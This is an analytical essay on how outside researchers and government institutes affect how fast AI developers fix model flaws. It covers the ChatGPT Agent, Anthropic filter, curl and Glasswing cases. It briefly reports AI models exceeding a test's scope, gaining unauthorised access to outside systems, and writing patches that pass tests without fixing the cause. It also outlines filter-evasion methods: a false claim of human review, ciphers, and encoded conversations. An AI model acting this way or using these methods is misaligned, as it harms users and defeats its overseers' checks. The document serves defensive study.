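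## Whether outside study slows or speeds mitigation

Finding a flaw reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Sceptics say hosting outside researchers delays fixes, while supporters say it speeds them up. Both may be right about the same company, because outside researchers can slow one part of the work and speed up another.

### The path from flaw to fix

The table divides the work into seven steps. In practice they overlap, and publication sometimes comes before the repair.

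| Step | How outsiders can add time | How they can save time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Contracts, vetting and accounts take weeks | A lasting arrangement avoids a new negotiation for each model |
| Discovery | Staff answer questions instead of running their own tests | Outsiders find flaws that staff would have found later or never |
| Report | Evaluators may hold back a finding until they finish their study | They can send engineers a working example the same day |
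| Confirmation | Staff have to check false or vague reports | A working attack shows that the flaw is real |
| Repair | Engineers put other repairs aside | Specialists can explain the cause and suggest a remedy |
| Check | The company may wait for outsiders to test again | They may notice that the repair stops only one version of an attack |
| Publication | Staff review drafts and negotiate redactions | A publication date gives the company a deadline |

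A delay in outside review affects safety only if fixes have to wait for the review. The public waited more than three months for two outside reviews of sections of an Anthropic report. METR published its review of the company's case on automated research on 5 November 2026, and it covered models from 15 July, 113 days earlier. Jurkovic and colleagues took 97 days, counted the same way, to publish a lighter review of another section.

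Anthropic may have learned the findings much sooner, since METR's staff had been interviewing its employees and reading its data since August. An earlier review supports this. METR (2026) first assessed a version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, presumably in response to METR's comments, nine days before METR published its review on 12 March. However, retraining a model takes much longer than revising a report.

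Discovering a problem can take far longer than any of this. Constantin reports that Anthropic failed to apply its biological-weapon filters to some contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. An outsider who noticed after two months could have shortened the lapse by about nine months, but would probably have needed access to internal records to notice it.

### Where outsiders cost time

Negotiation and onboarding take longest the first time. Altman answered Amodei's pledge on 12 September 2026. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after that date, and OpenAI announced its four agreements 65 days after it. Transluce was due to start work almost three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. These delays postponed any findings from the evaluators, but they didn't stop either company's staff from fixing flaws they already knew about.

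The demand on staff time is harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations need employees to oversee them, and that those experienced with secure access may have no time to spare. They suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a single liaison to handle evaluators' requests.

An example with invented numbers shows when hosting outside researchers is worth the staff time. Suppose a company is repairing 20 flaws, and hosting outsiders lengthens each repair from 10 days to 15. Together, the flaws stay open for 100 extra days. If the outsiders find another flaw 60 days before the company would have, that flaw is repaired 55 days sooner, after subtracting the 5 extra days of repair. Two such discoveries would more than make up for the delay, as would one if the flaw were twice as dangerous as the average. If the outsiders found only what the company already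 knew, nothing would offset the 100 days.

Evaluations before release can also delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders' time with unreleased models ranged from none to more than 20 business days. But a later launch doesn't necessarily delay mitigation. If the new model is dangerous, delaying its release by a month reduces the risk during that month. The delay does harm if the new model would have replaced one with weaker safeguards, because customers keep using the old one. A delay also doesn't reduce risk inside the company if employees are already using the new model.

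Outside tests sometimes cause incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute began a routine cybersecurity evaluation on 25 July 2026, and in some cases models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of the test. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI now wants clearer rules on when to stop a test and whom to notify. Without such rules, a company may spend the first days after an incident finding out what happened.

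The most serious objection is that attackers can also read research published before a fix. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of ordinary software flaws over 15 months. In about nine of those months, attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them, partly because many organisations can't install a patch as soon as it comes out.

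A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change a filter once and protect every customer immediately, so a report published after the repair gives attackers little. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing an attack on such a model may help attackers for as long as anyone uses it, and delaying publication by 30 days would not change that.

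### Fixes after government testing

The best-documented cases come from the British and American institutes that test models under voluntary agreements. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses the institutes had found in the company's safeguards.

The fastest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. In July 2025 CAISI, the American institute, found two new security flaws in it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. Its testers then combined the flaws with another technique that uses hidden instructions to hijack an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the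 customer on any website where they were logged in.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. The whole process took longer, since CAISI had studied the product before its release and attacked it afterwards, when customers could already use it. But the case shows that a fix can quickly follow a report if the report includes a working attack and the engineers have authority to act. It also shows why finding several small flaws can be useful, since staff who looked at either flaw alone might reasonably have given it low priority.

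The UK institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May to August 2025, it attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. The two teams met about once a week. The institute tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again, so OpenAI was fixing flaws while the testing was still under way.

The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain its filters. OpenAI also corrected settings that had let harmful material through without triggering moderation. By the end, the institute could still find attacks that worked across many harmful requests, but these required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. An ordinary attacker would probably have been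 banned before finding such an attack.

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's engineers also used outside researchers' findings to make fixes to ChatGPT Agent before its launch in July. According to its report, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

At Anthropic, the two institutes tested several versions of a filter system that is meant to detect jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found and how the company responded:

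- Testers got past the filters by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this.
- They disguised harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters. Anthropic improved the filters' ability to recognise them.
- They built a jailbreak that encoded whole conversations in a form the filters missed. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because blocking that one attack would have left similar ones open.

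Anthropic gives no repair times. A redesign presumably took much longer than a patch would have, but it may have saved the company from fixing a series of related attacks one at a time. Evaluators who judged companies only by how fast they closed each report would favor patches over redesigns.

OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after the outside tests described in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

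These cases show that outside testing can lead to quick and useful repairs, but not how often it does. The companies wrote the accounts and chose the examples. Announcements by UK AISI and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, support the general story but refer readers to the companies for details. Nobody knows when the companies' own staff would have found the same flaws, so nobody can calculate how much time the institutes saved.

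### Public pressure and internal disputes

A company may also act sooner because it expects other people to hear about a flaw. The best evidence on this comes from software security. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC, an American centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them to the companies responsible, and SecurityFocus, a website where researchers often published flaws directly. It compared how quickly companies released patches for public flaws and for flaws that were still secret.

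One study estimated that disclosing a flaw made software companies about 2.4 times as likely to patch it, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies also fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source software makers were quicker than closed-source ones.

Flaws were not made public at random, so the comparison may be misleading if public and secret flaws differed in other ways. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted the team's data for 2001 to 2003, questions the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches, but a simple plot can't settle the matter either. If people tended to keep the most dangerous flaws secret, companies might have hurried to fix those anyway, which would hide the effect of disclosure on the rest.

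A faster patch also does not necessarily reduce harm. Suppose immediate publication shortens a repair from 60 days to 31. Customers are exposed for 29 fewer days, but during those 31 days any attacker can learn about the flaw. Whether customers are better off depends on how many attackers already knew. A private report with a firm publication date may keep much of the pressure on the company while giving its engineers time to work.

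Arora and colleagues also found that companies fixed flaws faster when CERT/CC had handled them. They think this may reflect the centre's good contacts with companies and the value of its analysis. If so, a trusted intermediary can speed up repairs, as publicity can.

The effect could be weaker or stronger for AI companies than it was for software makers in the early 2000s. Customers can usually understand that a flaw exposes their passwords. They may find it harder to judge a report that a model could deceive its monitors, so they may put less pressure on the company. But a few famous AI companies attract far more attention from journalists and regulators than most software makers did.

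A company may also start mitigation before outsiders report anything. In 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While the company was still planning METR's review, it described changes it had made over the previous month. The prospect of a review may have encouraged these changes, but publicity about the incidents probably did too.

Outside evidence could also help safety staff win arguments inside the company. Suppose an in-house researcher asks for a two-week delay to fix a monitor, and the head of the product team says the danger is speculative. If an independent team has also concluded that the danger is real, managers can't easily dismiss the request as one employee's excessive caution. If that team is going to publish, managers also have to consider how a refusal will look. But if an outside evaluator finds nothing in a short test, the product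 team may use that result to overrule a worried employee who has seen more. Companies rarely describe such disputes in public, so there is little direct evidence of how often outside findings have either effect.

### A common way to report AI flaws

Most people who find a flaw in an AI model do not work with a government institute and have no engineer at the developer to contact. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system for them, modelled partly on practice in software security. Some of the team had also worked on the safe-harbour proposal.

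One proposal is for researchers to use a standard flaw report. They would identify the model and version, describe the flaw and the conditions under which it appears, name the policy it violates, and give enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it. This should speed up confirmation, because an engineer who receives only a screenshot may have to guess which version produced it and how many attempts it took. Researchers would also follow agreed rules of engagement, so that they know in advance which tests are acceptable.

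Developers would offer a legal safe harbour and run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws. Without such a programme, a researcher who finds that a chatbot encourages dangerous delusions may have nowhere suitable to send the evidence.

Finally, Longpre and colleagues call for shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers, and other companies build products on those models. At present, a researcher might have to find the right contact at each company. If five developers' models share a flaw and the researcher tells only one developer, the other four may first learn of it when that developer's fix becomes public, which may also be when attackers learn of it.

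CERT/CC's apparent success gives some reason to think a coordinator would help. But an AI flaw may be harder to describe than a software bug. A model can give a dangerous answer in three out of 100 attempts before an update and two out of 100 after it, without anybody being sure that anything has changed. A central database of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to thieves, so it would need strong security. And if reporting became easier, companies would receive more reports without having more people to deal with them.

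### When discovery outruns repair

Suppose outsiders send a company 40 valid reports a week and its engineers can fix 25. The backlog grows by 15 a week, so 180 reports are waiting after 12 weeks. If engineers work in order of arrival, a report arriving then waits about seven weeks, however dangerous the flaw. If four of each week's 40 reports describe severe flaws and engineers handle those first, they can fix every severe flaw within about a week, and the 180 reports still waiting all describe lesser flaws.

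Something similar has happened in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its most capable models. Anthropic reports many of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger. As of the 2 November ledger, Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In the previous eight weeks, it had added 11,813 findings to its overall total and only 15 fixes to the ledger, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

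Some of the delay came before maintainers knew about the flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that staff had reviewed by hand about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Other people may discover the same flaws while findings wait. By September, maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic told them.

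Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, which shifts the work of checking them from Anthropic to the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed a decision. If six in every 25 reports were valid, as among those curl's maintainer had decided, a team would have to read about 167 to find 40 real flaws. At an hour each, that would take four people about a week of full-time work, before any repairs. Other projects may see a higher share of valid reports, because curl's developers have been fixing security flaws for many years.

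Fixing the most serious flaws first works only if the ranking is accurate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In the example with 40 reports a week, Claude's proportion would make about 37 of them urgent. Engineers who can fix 25 a week would have about 140 urgent reports waiting after 12 weeks, with the most dangerous flaws scattered among them. The maintainers' proportion would make about 21 urgent, few enough to fix in the same week. Maintainers might sometimes underrate a flaw, but a ranking that puts nearly everything at the top doesn't help engineers decide what to fix first.

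AI can write repairs too, but someone has to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. More recent models may do better. Until models can repair flaws reliably, automatic repairs will shift some of the backlog from engineers who write fixes to engineers who review them.

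The ledger also makes the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Anthropic's model to find flaws in their own products, and that their repairs never appear in the ledger. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Companies can assign engineers to such repairs immediately, whereas a volunteer may have only a few free hours at the weekend.

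The ledger is only an analogy for outside research on AI models. In Glasswing, Anthropic is the outsider and the maintainers have to do the repairs, whereas when outsiders study Anthropic's models, the repairs fall to a rich company with a large technical staff. The flaws also differ. An engineer can often fix a software bug by correcting a few lines of code and then show that it has gone, but retraining a model to refuse one kind of attack may leave a variation open or make the model refuse harmless requests.

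The number of reports also differs greatly. The UK institute submitted a dozen or so over about three months, roughly one a week, and OpenAI handled them with no sign of a backlog. For detailed reports on advanced models, the limit still seems to be how many problems researchers find, rather than how many reports developers can handle. That could change quickly if many researchers used AI agents to search for jailbreaks and submitted whatever they found.

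### What decides the answer

Outside findings are most useful when engineers can still change the design easily. The UK institute tested OpenAI's prototypes for weeks before release, so the company could treat a failed safeguard as an ordinary engineering problem. If evaluators get a finished model five days before launch and find the same failure, the company has to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model with a known flaw. Companies that complain about last-minute findings can often avoid them by inviting evaluators earlier.

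The value of finding more flaws then depends on the capacity to fix them. As long as engineers can handle every serious report, another outside team will probably speed up mitigation. Once serious reports are waiting, the money for another team would do more good if it paid for engineers, better ranking of reports or retests of finished repairs. Turning outside researchers away would shorten the queue of reports but leave the flaws they would have found in place. It would be better to ask them to report grave flaws immediately and save the rest for a monthly list.

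Some problems that evaluators find can't be fixed quickly. If evaluators show that a company can't monitor its newest model, the only adequate mitigation may be to postpone the release or restrict the model's use inside the company. Outside evaluators can recommend these steps but can't order them. Their work will reduce the risk in time only if someone who can, such as an executive, a board committee or a regulator, sees the evidence before the launch and is willing to act on it.
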